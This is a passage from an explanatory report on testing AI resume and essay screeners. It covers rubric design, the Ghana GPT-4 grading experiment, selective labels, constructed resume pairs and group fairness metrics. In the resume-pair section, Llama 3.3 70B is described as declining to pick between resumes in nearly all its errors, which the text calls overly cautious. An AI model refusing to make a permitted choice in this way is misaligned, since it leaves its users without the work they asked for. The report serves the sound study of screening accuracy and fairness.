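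An employer can test an AI screener for the same problem by changing only the hobbies on 50 old resumes and checking whether the fit grade changes more than it does between repeated runs on the same resume. If it does, the simplest fix is to delete hobbies before screening.

### Turn "passion for the mission" into a grade

Suppose a charity that teaches adults to read is hiring someone to organise its volunteers. The charity asks for "passion for the mission" in its advertisement and tells the screener to rate applicants on this from 1 to 5. A 3 has no defined meaning for either the screener or the charity's staff.

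The charity should begin by asking what passion would lead a person to do in the job. Its managers might say that earlier organisers who left within months had never worked with adult learners before and found they disliked it. A first definition could be "has chosen to spend time helping adults learn, and understands what they find difficult". But an applicant could easily have one of these qualities without the other. Stuart and colleagues recommend that the description of a grade, which they call an anchor, should contain only things that plausibly go together. It should also be possible to disprove with evidence, and it should describe the person rather than what they wrote. The charity therefore keeps the first half of its definition and makes the second half a separate criterion.

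It then lists the evidence that counts. Paid work, volunteering and help for a relative or neighbour count equally, since people who need a wage can't volunteer as much. Adjectives, hobbies, the name of a university and the quality of the prose don't count. Because many resumes would contain no evidence for this criterion, the application form asks everyone to describe a time they helped an adult learn something, including when it was and how long it lasted.

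| Grade | What is true of the applicant | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Has regularly helped adults learn for a year or more | Ran a weekly prison reading group for two years |
| 2 | Has regularly helped adults learn for less than a year | Gave a neighbour weekly English lessons for four months |
| 1 | Has helped adults learn once or twice | Assisted at a one-day literacy event |
| No evidence | Unknown | "I am deeply passionate about literacy" |

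"No evidence" means that the charity doesn't know, so it should leave the criterion out of that applicant's average or ask a follow-up question instead of giving the lowest grade. Models need an explicit instruction to do this. In the test by Vaishampayan and colleagues, GPT-4 gave applicants without certificates the lowest grade even when the job required none.

Stuart and colleagues tested for the same problem by adding a criterion from an unrelated profession to each rubric, such as a sales skill for a graphic designer. With no evidence, a grader should rate low, medium and high as equally likely. Two versions of their GPT-5 grader did so in 87% and 80% of tests, and favoured a grade without evidence in the rest. An employer can run the same test by adding an irrelevant criterion and counting how often the screener answers "no evidence".

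Next, two members of staff independently grade the same 40 old applications. Suppose they agree on 22. When they read the other 18 together, they find that ten depend on whether training colleagues at work counts as helping adults learn. They add a rule that it does and grade 40 new applications, because they would remember the old ones. If they now agree on 33, the criterion is usable, and the screener can grade the same 40 so that its grades can be compared with each of theirs. If they still agree on only about half after rewriting the criterion again, the charity should drop it from screening, because there is no settled judgment to check the screener against.

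The new criterion measures a record of helping adults learn, not passion, and someone may have built up that record out of duty or to improve a resume. It also misses a person who cares deeply but has spent the past five years working two jobs. The vague version would have measured how convincingly people write about passion, or how much they resemble the reader, and nobody could have checked it, even though it was meant to measure passion itself. The charity should call the criterion "experience of helping adults learn", give it no more weight than such experience deserves, and check later whether people with high grades on it stay longer. It can ask about passion at the interview, where it can at least ask follow-up questions.

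### Can language models apply a rubric?

Models can grade short written answers about as people do when given a clear rubric. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, Rubin and Grissom (2026) used answers that aspiring school principals in Tennessee gave to questions about hiring teachers. One question asked them to choose between a teacher with excellent results whom parents found too strict and a popular teacher with weaker results. Trained people and six language models scored 188 written answers, averaging 49 words, and 124 transcribed interview answers, averaging 253 words. The rubric covered how convincing the reasoning was and which priorities the person mentioned, including fit with the school's culture.

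The researchers gave each model definitions only, then added examples, then added a reason for each example's score. They defined words such as "leadership" explicitly, because a model may interpret a word differently from how a school uses it. They used a quarter of the answers to develop the prompts and tested the models on the rest. More detailed prompts and stronger models produced more consistent scores, which aligned strongly with those of the trained scorers.

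The study supports using models to judge what an answer contains, such as whether the principals mentioned culture fit. But the text doesn't show whether an applicant who writes movingly about children will last two years in a village school, and even a model that applies the rubric perfectly may be little help in predicting that.

### The Ghana experiment

The fellowship that Awuah and colleagues studied comes closer to testing that. It is run by a Ghanaian nonprofit that places recent graduates in disadvantaged rural schools for two years and makes offers to 15 to 20% of applicants. In 2023, 697 eligible applicants each wrote six essays for the experiment. In four of them, applicants explained why they wanted the job, what an excellent education is, how they would contribute as alumni and how the organisation's core beliefs resonated with them. In the other two, they described a challenge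 they had overcome, as a sign of grit, and two times they had led others.

Graders gave each essay 1 to 5 points, and anyone with at least 18 of the 30 points qualified for a day of in-person assessment, which consisted of a problem-solving exercise, a group activity, a mock lesson and an interview. Assessors who had not graded the essays and did not know how the applicant had qualified scored each part out of 100. Applicants who averaged 50 or more received an offer.

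GPT-4 graded all the essays, using the organisation's rubric and no graded examples. Staff graded them too, some with AI advice and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned each applicant to one of three pipelines, which used either the staff's own grade, the AI's grade or the grade staff gave after seeing the AI's advice.

| | Staff only | AI only | Staff with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
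| Applicants | 194 | 175 | 328 |
| Average total, out of 30 | 17.7 | 22.2 | 18.5 |
| Qualified for assessment | 59% | 93% | 66% |
| Attended | 28% | 48% | 33% |
| Received an offer | 21% | 39% | 25% |
| Accepted | 15% | 26% | 16% |

After adjustment for differences such as application length, letting the AI decide raised offers by 84% and hires by 73% compared with staff alone. Giving staff the AI's advice did not significantly raise either. When staff's own grade differed from the AI's, their final grade still differed from it 81% of the time. They were much more willing to lower a grade on the AI's advice than to raise one. Grading with advice also took 13 to 17% longer.

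GPT-4 put the essays in a similar order to the staff but tended to give higher grades. Its grade matched the staff's on 36% of essays, compared with 44% for two members of staff, so it would have looked poor by the usual standard of agreement with people. But most of the mismatches were in one direction, as GPT-4 gave the higher grade in 56% of cases and the lower in only 8%. The full table of grades implies a correlation of about 0.47 between GPT-4 and the staff, close to the 0.52 between two members of staff.

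Staff and GPT-4 could interpret the same rubric differently. Staff gave 37% of answers about the core beliefs a 1, which the rubric reserves for answers that don't refer to any of them. GPT-4 gave a 1 to only 6%, so the two must have differed on what counts as a reference. In the essay on overcoming a challenge, a 4 required more than one challenge, and a 5 also required the applicant to say what they would have done differently. So an applicant who described only one challenge could get at most a 3, even if they reflected on it at length. Staff essentially never gave this essay a 5, while GPT-4 did a fifth of the time.

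### How much of the gain came from inviting more people

GPT-4's higher scores matter because the cutoff was fixed at 18. Staff totals averaged just below that, so many applicants narrowly failed. GPT-4's average was well above it, so letting GPT-4 decide meant inviting almost everyone.

Staff invited 115 of their 194 applicants, and 40 of those received offers, or 35 per 100 invitations. The AI invited 162 of 175, and 68 received offers, or 42 per 100. If staff had invited 93% of their applicants, as the AI did, and offers had stayed at 35 per 100 invitations, 32% of all their applicants would have received one. Inviting more people would therefore account for nearly two-thirds of the difference between the 21% of applicants who received offers under staff screening and the 39% under AI screening. This estimate assumes that the extra people would have done as well as those the staff chose.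 If they were weaker, inviting more people explains less of the difference.

Awuah and colleagues compared the highest-ranked applicants in each pipeline to separate the effect of choosing better applicants from the effect of inviting more of them. About 32% of the staff's top 50 received an offer, and the rate for the AI's top 50 was 17 percentage points higher. For the top ten, the gap was 37 points. Both gaps are statistically significant, so the AI probably ranked applicants better than the staff did.

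But how much better is uncertain. The top-ten comparison involves only 63 people in three pipelines, including ties. The offer rate also counts people who never came to the assessment. About 71% of the AI's top ten received offers, so at least 71% attended, while only about half of everyone invited did. Attendance may reflect motivation, but the organisation often scheduled assessments at short notice on fixed dates, and many people couldn't come. Among those who attended, 81% of the AI's choices and 73% of the staff's received an offer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

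Among applicants who attended, essay grades correlated with assessment scores at 0.35 in the AI pipeline and 0.07 in the staff pipeline. This difference is weaker evidence for the AI's grading than it looks, because range restriction lowered the staff's correlation more. The staff's cutoff had removed 41% of their applicants, and the AI's only 7%. When the researchers compared both sets of grades for all 247 people who attended, the AI's grades seemed to predict assessment scores better, but the difference was not significant.

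An organisation in the same position could get much of the benefit by lowering its staff's cutoff from 18. That makes sense when, as here, places go unfilled because there are too few good candidates, and the organisation can afford to assess more people. An employer with ten interview slots can't invite 93% of applicants, so it would gain only from the better ranking.

The result also comes from only one model, a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that is more than three years old. When the researchers later had other models grade the same essays, the average score per essay was 3.70 for GPT-4, 3.51 for GPT-4o, 3.49 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.07 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini's average implies a total of about 18.4, barely above the cutoff. With Gemini, the same rubric and cutoff would have sent far fewer people to the assessment, and most of the gain from inviting more people would have disappeared.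 This is another reason to compare a model with staff when both pick the same number of people, rather than using a fixed score cutoff.

The experiment is still evidence against relying on agreement with past decisions to evaluate AI screening. An employer might have rejected GPT-4 because it so rarely agreed with staff, yet the people GPT-4 chose did at least as well in blind assessments as those the staff chose.

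### When a machine writes the essay

Awuah and colleagues ran the essays through detection software, which classified 45% of them as AI-written. The software had flagged none of the previous year's essays, which were written before ChatGPT came out. About 60% of applicants had submitted at least one AI-written essay, and 32% had submitted an entirely AI-written application. The AI-written essays were longer, harder to read, and 55% less likely to contain specific information such as the applicant's university.

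Staff scored machine-written essays about 0.3 points higher than other essays, and GPT-4 scored them about 0.45 points higher. Staff became more sceptical of machine-written essays as they graded more of them, although authorship was not part of the rubric. Staff were also more likely to override the AI's advice on these essays. The researchers suggest that staff saw a machine-written essay as a sign of laziness or lack of interest.

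The later assessments don't support the suspicion that applicants who used AI were unmotivated. The AI pipeline invited nearly everyone, so its results approximate how all applicants would have done in person. Offers went to about 43% of those with fully AI-written applications and 37% of the rest. The first group had only about 60 people, so the true difference could be substantial in either direction.

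Employers could once learn something about an applicant's motivation from an essay because it took time to write. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studied this on the job site Freelancer.com by measuring how closely freelancers' proposals addressed the particular job. Before language models, employers could treat a tailored proposal as a rough measure of effort, because the same person wrote more closely tailored proposals when they spent longer reading the advertisement and writing. This effort also predicted whether they completed the job.

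That measure has lost much of its value. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the site after it introduced a tool that writes cover letters. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job and employer callbacks fell by about half, and employers relied more on freelancers' work histories. A screener that rewards tailored letters may do well on records from before such tools existed, then fail on current applicants, who all send them.

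AI help does not always make screening much less accurate, and sometimes it makes applications more informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran experiments in hiring and startup investing. They estimated that applicants' access to ChatGPT made screening 4 to 9% less accurate, but more accurate for applicants from non-English-speaking countries. The effect depends on whom the tool helps more. Applicants become harder to tell apart if it gives weak ones the polish that strong ones already had, but it can reveal the ability of strong applicants who had been held back by their English.

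Rubrics that reward the form of an answer are especially easy for a machine to satisfy. The Ghanaian rubric gave higher marks for a second example or a named career plan, and a language model can produce both in seconds. The researchers also expanded GPT-4's instructions with qualities that the model had found in sample answers. For a score of 3 on the education essay, these included "displaying passion and enthusiasm", which a language model can also do easily in writing.

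An employer can test for this weakness before using a criterion. The employer gives a language model the essay question and the job advertisement, but no facts about any applicant, and has it write 20 answers. If the screener gives most of them a 4 or a 5, a high grade doesn't show that an applicant is motivated. The employer can then ask applicants for facts it can check, such as where they worked, for how long and who supervised them.

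## Test against more than past decisions

A shortlist records whom recruiters chose to interview, not who would have done the job well. If a screener picks a better candidate than the recruiters did, a test against the shortlist counts that pick as an error.

Suppose again that a recruiter interviewed 20 of 200 applicants and that a screener's top 20 includes 10 of them, which gives it an F1 of 0.50. Suppose also that 12 of the recruiter's choices and 15 of the screener's would do the job well. The screener's list is better, but the recruiter's list would score a perfect 1.0. An employer that tuned the screener to raise its F1 would probably hire fewer good employees. The Ghana experiment with GPT-4 came close to this situation.

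Past decisions still contain information about the job. A recruiter may know something that the job description leaves out, such as that the last two people without shift experience quit within a month. In Cowgill (2020), *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, experienced recruiters at a large company rated applicants whom an algorithm had already approved. Their ratings helped predict who would pass the interviews, but added nothing once the algorithm's score was known.

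A screener that disagrees with recruiters far more than they disagree with each other either has found something they miss or is misreading the resumes. Someone has to read the disputed applications to find out which. If the screener ranks an applicant higher because it counted six years of army logistics work that the recruiter overlooked, the employer can defend the choice. If nobody can explain the choice, the employer should treat it as a warning. Agreement therefore works best as a minimum requirement. A screener should match the shortlist much better than chance and about as well as a second recruiter would, but employers have little reason to prefer one that matches it more closely than that.

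Cowgill gives another reason not to aim for a close match with past decisions when a model learns from the employer's records. In his mathematical model of hiring, recruiters are biased against some good applicants but also inconsistent, so they occasionally let one through. The algorithm can learn from those exceptions that such people succeed. If the recruiters were perfectly consistent, the records would contain no exceptions, and the algorithm would copy the bias while fitting the records very well. Inconsistent decisions are harder to predict, so an employer that uses algorithms only where they fit past decisions closely will avoid the cases where they could help most.

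### Selective labels

Using a later outcome, such as passing the interview, only partly solves the problem, because the employer knows that outcome only for the people it interviewed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In the example, the results might look like this.

| Chosen by | Applicants | Passed the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter and screener | 10 | 8 |
| Recruiter only | 10 | 4 |
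| Screener only | 10 | Unknown |

The recruiter's list produced 12 passes from 20 interviews. The screener's list would have produced between 8 and 18. Counting only the known cases gives the screener a pass rate of 80%, but the recruiter chose those candidates too. Counting the unknown cases as failures is just as misleading, and gives 40%.

The comparison depends only on the applicants that one side chose and the other didn't. Four of the recruiter's ten passed, so the screener's list is better if at least five of its ten would pass, and worse if three or fewer would. The employer can't calculate this from the old records, so it has to interview people it would normally reject.

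The most direct remedy is to interview a random sample of the rejected applicants. If the employer interviews 18 of the 180 and two pass, it can estimate that it rejected about 20 good applicants. But the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 59, and 16 of the 18 interviews didn't find a good applicant. The employer could instead sample only from the applicants whom the screener recommends and the recruiter rejects. This takes far fewer interviews and shows which list is better, but it can't reveal good applicants whom both the screener and the recruiter overlooked.

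A less disruptive option is to randomise close calls. If a recruiter has filled 15 of 20 places and considers another 15 applicants about equally good, the employer can choose the last five at random. The employer loses little, because the recruiter had no clear preference. After several vacancies, it can check whether the randomly chosen applicants with higher screener scores passed more often. The result applies only to borderline applicants, but a new screener is most likely to change the decisions about them.

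An employer that doesn't want to run a randomised experiment may already have useful data if it assigned applications to recruiters at random. Suppose two recruiters each received 1,000 applications this way. The strict one interviewed 100 applicants, of whom 50 passed, and the lenient one interviewed 150, of whom 65 passed. The 50 extra interviews produced 15 extra passes, so applicants whom only the lenient recruiter would interview pass about 30% of the time. This assumes that the lenient recruiter would also have interviewed everyone the strict one did, which is doubtful if the two look for different things.

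Li and colleagues used such differences between recruiters at the Fortune 500 company they studied. They found that among applicants whose interview depended on getting a lenient recruiter, those their main model scored highly were more likely to be hired. That model was designed to favour some applicants with unusual backgrounds, because the company had seldom interviewed anyone like them and would learn more from doing so. They estimated that it would have chosen applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. People still made the hiring decisions, so the result shows that the model was better at finding candidates the company wanted, but not necessarily at finding better employees.

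### An experiment with rejected applicants

Cowgill tested an algorithm on the people recruiters would have turned down. A company hiring software engineers had trained the algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would receive an offer. The algorithm was an older type of statistical text model, not a language model. It scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave roughly 800 at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company then picked half of the 800 at random and guaranteed them an interview, while recruiters screened the rest as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

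Recruiters working alone interviewed about half of the applicants the algorithm had approved. They rejected about 30%, and the remaining 20% or so withdrew. In the guaranteed group, that 30% would be about 120 people, and 37% of them passed their interviews. The recruiters would therefore have rejected about 44 people who were good enough for an offer. A test against the recruiters' decisions would have counted all 120 as the algorithm's mistakes.

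These applicants were also 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the algorithm and the recruiters chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added or deleted. That is a crude measure, even though colleagues reviewed all the code. The March 2020 draft is also missing some of the comparison figures, so the 37% is easier to rely on than the 14%.

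The algorithm was helped by the company's practice of making an offer to anyone who passed, so an extra good applicant never took someone else's place, and by its several hundred thousand old applications for the same job. An employer with five interview slots and 250 applications could not expect the same result, but it could copy the design on a small scale. The design is relatively easy to defend to applicants, because the experiment gave some people an interview they would not have had, without taking one from anyone else.

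The company also had to hide the algorithm's choices from the recruiters. When Cowgill told recruiters that the algorithm had approved an applicant, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 60% when they judged independently. An employer that shows recruiters the scores during such a trial will find far fewer disagreements to learn from.

### Resumes with a known order

Another approach avoids human decisions by constructing pairs of resumes in which one is better by design. Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions from the hiring platform Greenhouse and had language models list the required and preferred qualifications in each. The models then wrote a base resume that met exactly the requirements. They removed one to three required qualifications to make a weaker version and added one to three preferred ones to make a stronger version. The better resume in each pair has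 all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more, so nobody has to decide whether a degree outweighs two years of experience.

The researchers also made pairs of resumes with equal qualifications. They reworded the base resume and added details that should not matter, such as different names. A screener should decline to choose between the two resumes in a pair.

They define criterion validity as the share of unequal pairs in which the screener picks the better resume, and discriminant validity as the share of equal pairs in which it declines to choose. Psychologists who study hiring usually use "criterion validity" to mean how well a score predicts an outcome such as job performance. A supplier that quotes a criterion validity of 0.97 on constructed pairs has therefore not shown that its product predicts job performance.

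The table gives results for six of the nine models. Where there are two figures, the lower is for resumes written by Claude and the higher for those written by Gemini. The last column covers software engineering jobs only.

| Model | Better resume chosen, one qualification changed | Better resume chosen, three changed | Share of errors that were refusals to choose | Equal pairs left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
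| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.99 | 93% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83–0.90 | 0.98–0.99 | 90% | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82–0.88 | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74–0.82 | 0.96–0.99 | 88% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64–0.67 | 0.73–0.81 | 35% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44–0.50 | 0.76–0.88 | 94% | 0.96 |

The best models rarely missed a difference of three qualifications, but they missed roughly one in ten differences of a single qualification. Small differences matter most in practice because applicants close to the cutoff tend to be similar.

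When two resumes differ by one qualification, Llama 3.3 70B appears to do no better than a coin toss, but in nearly all its errors it chose neither resume. This was overly cautious, but a recruiter could still have read both. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B scores higher on these pairs, yet most of its errors were choices of the weaker resume. It also picked a winner in 82% of the equally qualified pairs. An employer that looked only at criterion validity on the hardest pairs, those with one qualification changed, would prefer the worse model.

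Rewording the prompt changed the results for equal pairs (discriminant validity) much more, on average, than it changed criterion validity. Claude Sonnet 4's discriminant validity fell from 0.95 to 0.72 when a language model reworded the prompt, and Gemma's rose from 0.37 to 0.89 with a different rewording by a person. An employer should therefore run equal pairs with the exact prompt it plans to use.

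Models also did slightly worse when the changed qualification was a soft skill, such as passion or curiosity (0.81), than when it was an educational credential (0.85). These resumes state the soft skill outright, so real applications are probably harder to judge.

To check this, Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with resumes that people had posted on Reddit, adding and removing qualifications in the same way. Criterion validity for software engineering fell by 0.09 on average. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 0.97 to 0.92 and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.72 to 0.43, while Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same, which suggests that invented resumes are more useful for comparing screeners than for predicting how often a screener will be right.

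The researchers describe a good score as necessary but not sufficient. A model may pass and still miss subtler differences between real applicants, who seldom differ by only one qualification. The method also treats all relevant qualifications as equally important. Language models wrote the resumes, and their mistakes can affect the results. The researchers read 80 of the pairs and removed four that had minor errors.

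Using the job description as the standard also limits the test. If an employer asks for a degree that the job doesn't need, a screener is marked correct for preferring applicants who have one. The test measures whether a screener can follow the stated requirements, so the employer has to check separately whether those requirements are right.

The newest models in the test date from 2025, and companies have released stronger ones since, so employers should look for newer results. For example, Roy and colleagues ran a similar test on later open-weight models and found that the choice often depended on which resume came first. An even better test uses pairs built from the employer's own job descriptions and runs them on the model it intends to use. If the model chooses correctly in 90 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 0.83 to 0.94, which is precise enough to rule out a poor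 screener.

### Experiments that followed applicants further

Some researchers have followed applicants past the shortlist. The largest recent experiments tested AI systems that interview applicants rather than read resumes, so an employer can't use the results to judge a resume screener, but the experiments do show how to run a stronger test.

Aka and colleagues ran their two experiments on the platform of micro1, which developed the AI interviewer, and two of the four authors are affiliated with the company. In the larger experiment, 34,493 people applied for a junior software job. The researchers randomly assigned about three-quarters of them to start with an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. Of the 35 people shortlisted from this group, 54% passed the hiring manager's blind interview, compared with 34% of the 35 whom recruiters chose without AI interviews.

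That is 19 people against 12. If the two routes were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. The gap may also have causes other than the information from the interviews. The AI route started with almost three times as many applicants, which could account for up to 4.5 of the 20 percentage points, according to the researchers' simulation. Only a quarter of the people invited completed the AI interview, and recruiters in practice ignored the rest. Those who finished may have wanted a job more. Even those who finished but failed were more likely to have found a new job five months later than those who never finished (21% against 16%).

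The smaller experiment is better evidence, because all 1,108 applicants had completed the AI interview and the only difference was whether the recruiter saw the report. When recruiters saw the report, 46% of the applicants they shortlisted passed the manager's interview, compared with 29% when they didn't. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. Recruiters who saw the report chose people with lower resume scores but stronger skills in the interview.

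The experiments also suggest that any screener that sees only resumes can read them accurately and still advance the wrong person, because some people list skills they don't have. In the larger experiment, 21% of the people who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required skill in which they could not show even basic knowledge. An independent software developer who checked 60 transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's judgments about whether people had the skills.

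In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) tracked applicants after they were hired. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview by a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, and the AI agent belonged to PSG Global Solutions, the recruiting firm in the study. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire.

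Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. That could just mean recruiters had become less strict, so the later outcomes matter more. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that these applicants were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be working there after 30 days. Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

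It is less clear whether the individual hires were better. If starts rose by 18% and the number still there after 30 days rose by 17%, people who started were about equally likely to stay in both groups. But Chicago Booth also says that those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay once they started, which doesn't fit the other two figures. Thirty days is also a short time for judging a hire.

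Few employers could run an experiment of this size, but any employer can record how its new hires perform and compare that with the scores they received as applicants. The managers who rate them should not see those scores. An employer needs about 85 hires for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between score and performance, and range restriction makes the true correlation smaller among hires than among all applicants. None of the MATS cohorts with mentor ratings was that large. A company that hires ten people a year for a role would need about eight and a half years, and would have replaced the screener by then. The most useful outcome it can collect in time is the result of an interview by someone who hasn't seen the score.

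## Compare how groups fare

An employer can use the records used to calculate F1 to check whether a screener advances some groups less often than others, or makes more mistakes about them. The employer also needs the separate file of applicants' declared gender and ethnicity.

### The impact ratio

Suppose 100 men and 80 women apply for a job, and the screener advances 30 of the men and 18 of the women. The selection rates are 0.30 for men and 0.225 for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the women's ratio is 0.225/0.30, or 0.75.

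US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure puts a group at a disadvantage, intentionally or not. *Questions & Answers*, guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies, describes this four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb, not a legal definition. The rule's future is uncertain because the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the underlying guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The calculation, which leaves out applicants who withdrew, remains useful as a first check.

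### Small pools and large pools

The usual significance test divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups combined, 48/180 or 0.267. The result is 0.075/0.066, or about 1.1, well below the 1.96 that statisticians usually require for significance. If the screener had drawn 48 names at random, women would have done at least this badly about one time in six. Replacing one selected man with a woman would raise the ratio to 0.82.

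Random draws from this pool would put one sex or the other below 0.80 about 30% of the time. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) found the same problem in simulations, where the rule often signalled adverse impact when the groups did not differ.

But a screener may still select groups at different rates even if the test finds no significant difference. If the true selection rates were 0.30 and 0.225, a test with 180 applicants would detect the gap only about one time in five. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 1,100 applicants, or six rounds of this size. The guidelines allow the agencies to consider results over a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable (EEOC, 2024).

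In very large pools, a gap can be statistically significant even when the impact ratio is above four-fifths. Suppose the screener advances 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,240 of 8,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.93, well above four-fifths, but z is 2.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. At the men's rate, another 160 women would have advanced. Under the guidelines, a gap this small can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

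The ratio can also miss a large difference in rejection rates when a screener passes nearly everyone. The EEOC gives the example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, which would exclude 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white ones. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, for a ratio of 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. An employer that uses AI only to remove hopeless applications should compare rejection rates as well.

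### Recall for each group

Selection rates don't show whether the screener chose the right people in each group. Suppose the recruiters interviewed 25 of the 100 men and 20 of the 80 women. The screener selected 30 men, including 20 of those interviewed, and 18 women, including 11 of those interviewed. Recall is 0.80 for men and 0.55 for women, a difference that the overall F1 of 0.67 doesn't show.

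If the screener had advanced six more women who had not been interviewed, the impact ratio would have been 1.00, but women's recall would still have been 0.55. A screener can therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule even if it selects men accurately and women almost at random.

With only 45 interviewees, even this gap of 25 percentage points is not quite statistically significant (z = 1.8). The employer should report the number of interviewees in each group beside the recall figures.

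### A perfect score can hide discrimination

Suppose instead that the recruiters interviewed 30 of the 100 men and only 12 of the 80 women, although the women were equally qualified. The recruiters' impact ratio is 0.15/0.30, or 0.50. A screener with an F1 of 1 picks the same 42 people, so its impact ratio is also 0.50.

It also passes the recall test, with a recall of 1.00 for both sexes. This is because the test includes only the women whom the recruiters chose, not those they wrongly turned down.

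A fairer screener would score worse against the recruiters' decisions. If it gave the 42 places to 23 men and 19 women, roughly in proportion to the applicants, it could match at most 35 of the recruiters' choices, for an F1 of 0.83. The employer should therefore calculate the recruiters' impact ratio before testing any product. A low ratio doesn't prove that the recruiters discriminated, because the groups may differ in relevant qualifications, but it does mean that a screener's close agreement with them isn't evidence that the screener is fair.

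### Equal selection or equal errors

When recruiters interviewed a larger share of one group than another, a useful screener generally can't have both equal selection rates and equal error rates across the two groups. If p is the share of a group that recruiters interviewed, t is the share of those interviewees whom the screener advances (recall), and f is the share of the group's other applicants whom it advances, the group's selection rate is tp + f(1 − p). If t and f are the same for two groups, their selection rates differ by (t − f)(p₁ − p₂). This difference is zero only if recruiters interviewed equal shares of both groups or the screener advances interviewees and other applicants at the same rate.

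Suppose t is 0.80 and f is 0.10 for both sexes, with the base rates above of 0.30 for men and 0.15 for women. The screener advances 31% of men and 20.5% of women, a ratio of 0.66. To advance 31% of women with t unchanged, it would have to advance 22% of the women the recruiters rejected, compared with 10% of the men they rejected.

The more the employer trusts the label, the more weight recall deserves relative to selection rates. If the label comes from blind interviews with a random sample of applicants, equal recall means that good candidates in each group have the same chance of passing the screen. If the label is an old shortlist that favoured men, equal recall preserves that preference, and comparing selection rates is a better way to detect it.

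### Why deleting names is not enough

A screener that isn't given names can still learn to prefer one group through proxies, details that indicate a person's group without stating it. A postcode can indicate ethnicity in a segregated city. A degree from a women's college can indicate gender, and so can a career gap, because more women than men stop work to raise children.

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants are equally qualified, but past recruiters shortlisted 10 of the Black applicants and 20 of the white ones. In the east of the city live 60 of the Black applicants and 20 of the white ones, and the rest live in the west. If recruiters shortlisted each group at the same rate in both districts, they chose 10 of the 80 applicants from the east and 20 of the 120 from the west. A model trained only on postcodes and these decisions learns that applicants from the west are shortlisted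 more often. If it fills 30 places from the west at random, it will pick 10 Black and 20 white applicants on average, the same ratio as the recruiters.

Deleting the postcode helps only if nothing else in the resume reveals the same information, and a school or previous workplace often does. The employer can check by training a simple model to guess declared gender or ethnicity from the redacted resumes. An AUC well above 0.5 means proxies remain. The employer can then remove one suspect item at a time, run the screener again and see whether the impact ratio changes.

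Some proxies are also real qualifications. Most people with a nursing licence are women, but a hospital can't ignore the licence. A career gap is easier to drop, since few employers could say what it has to do with the job.

### A supplier tests its own product

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* compares Match Score, a model made by the hiring software company Eightfold, with nine general-purpose language models. All four authors work for Eightfold. The study used roughly 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, and a single label covered on-site interviews, offers and hires. The resumes had no names or locations, and the sample prompt included an instruction not to judge candidates on race or sex.

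Match Score reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the best general models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. The F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.753 for Match Score and 0.749 for GPT-4.1. The study doesn't give the base rate, so readers can't compare either F1 score with the score from simply advancing every candidate.

To calculate the impact ratios, the researchers counted candidates as selected if they scored at or above a model's median. The table shows Match Score and the two general models for which they published full results.

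| Group | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.928 |
| Men | 0.933 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Asian | 0.957 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Black | 0.988 | 0.860 | 0.810 |
| Hispanic | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.705 |
| Native American | 0.996 | 0.774 | 0.698 |
| Pacific Islander | 0.996 | 0.841 | 0.787 |
| Two or more races | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.821 |
| White | 0.989 | 0.895 | 0.859 |
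| Lowest group by race and gender | 0.897 | 0.773 | 0.673 |

GPT-4o treated men and women almost identically but selected Native American candidates much less often than Asian ones, so a small gender gap is little evidence of a small racial gap. When the researchers combined race and gender, every general model had at least one group below 0.80. Match Score's lowest figure for a combined group is 0.906 in the summary, but the detailed results list 0.897 for Native American men.

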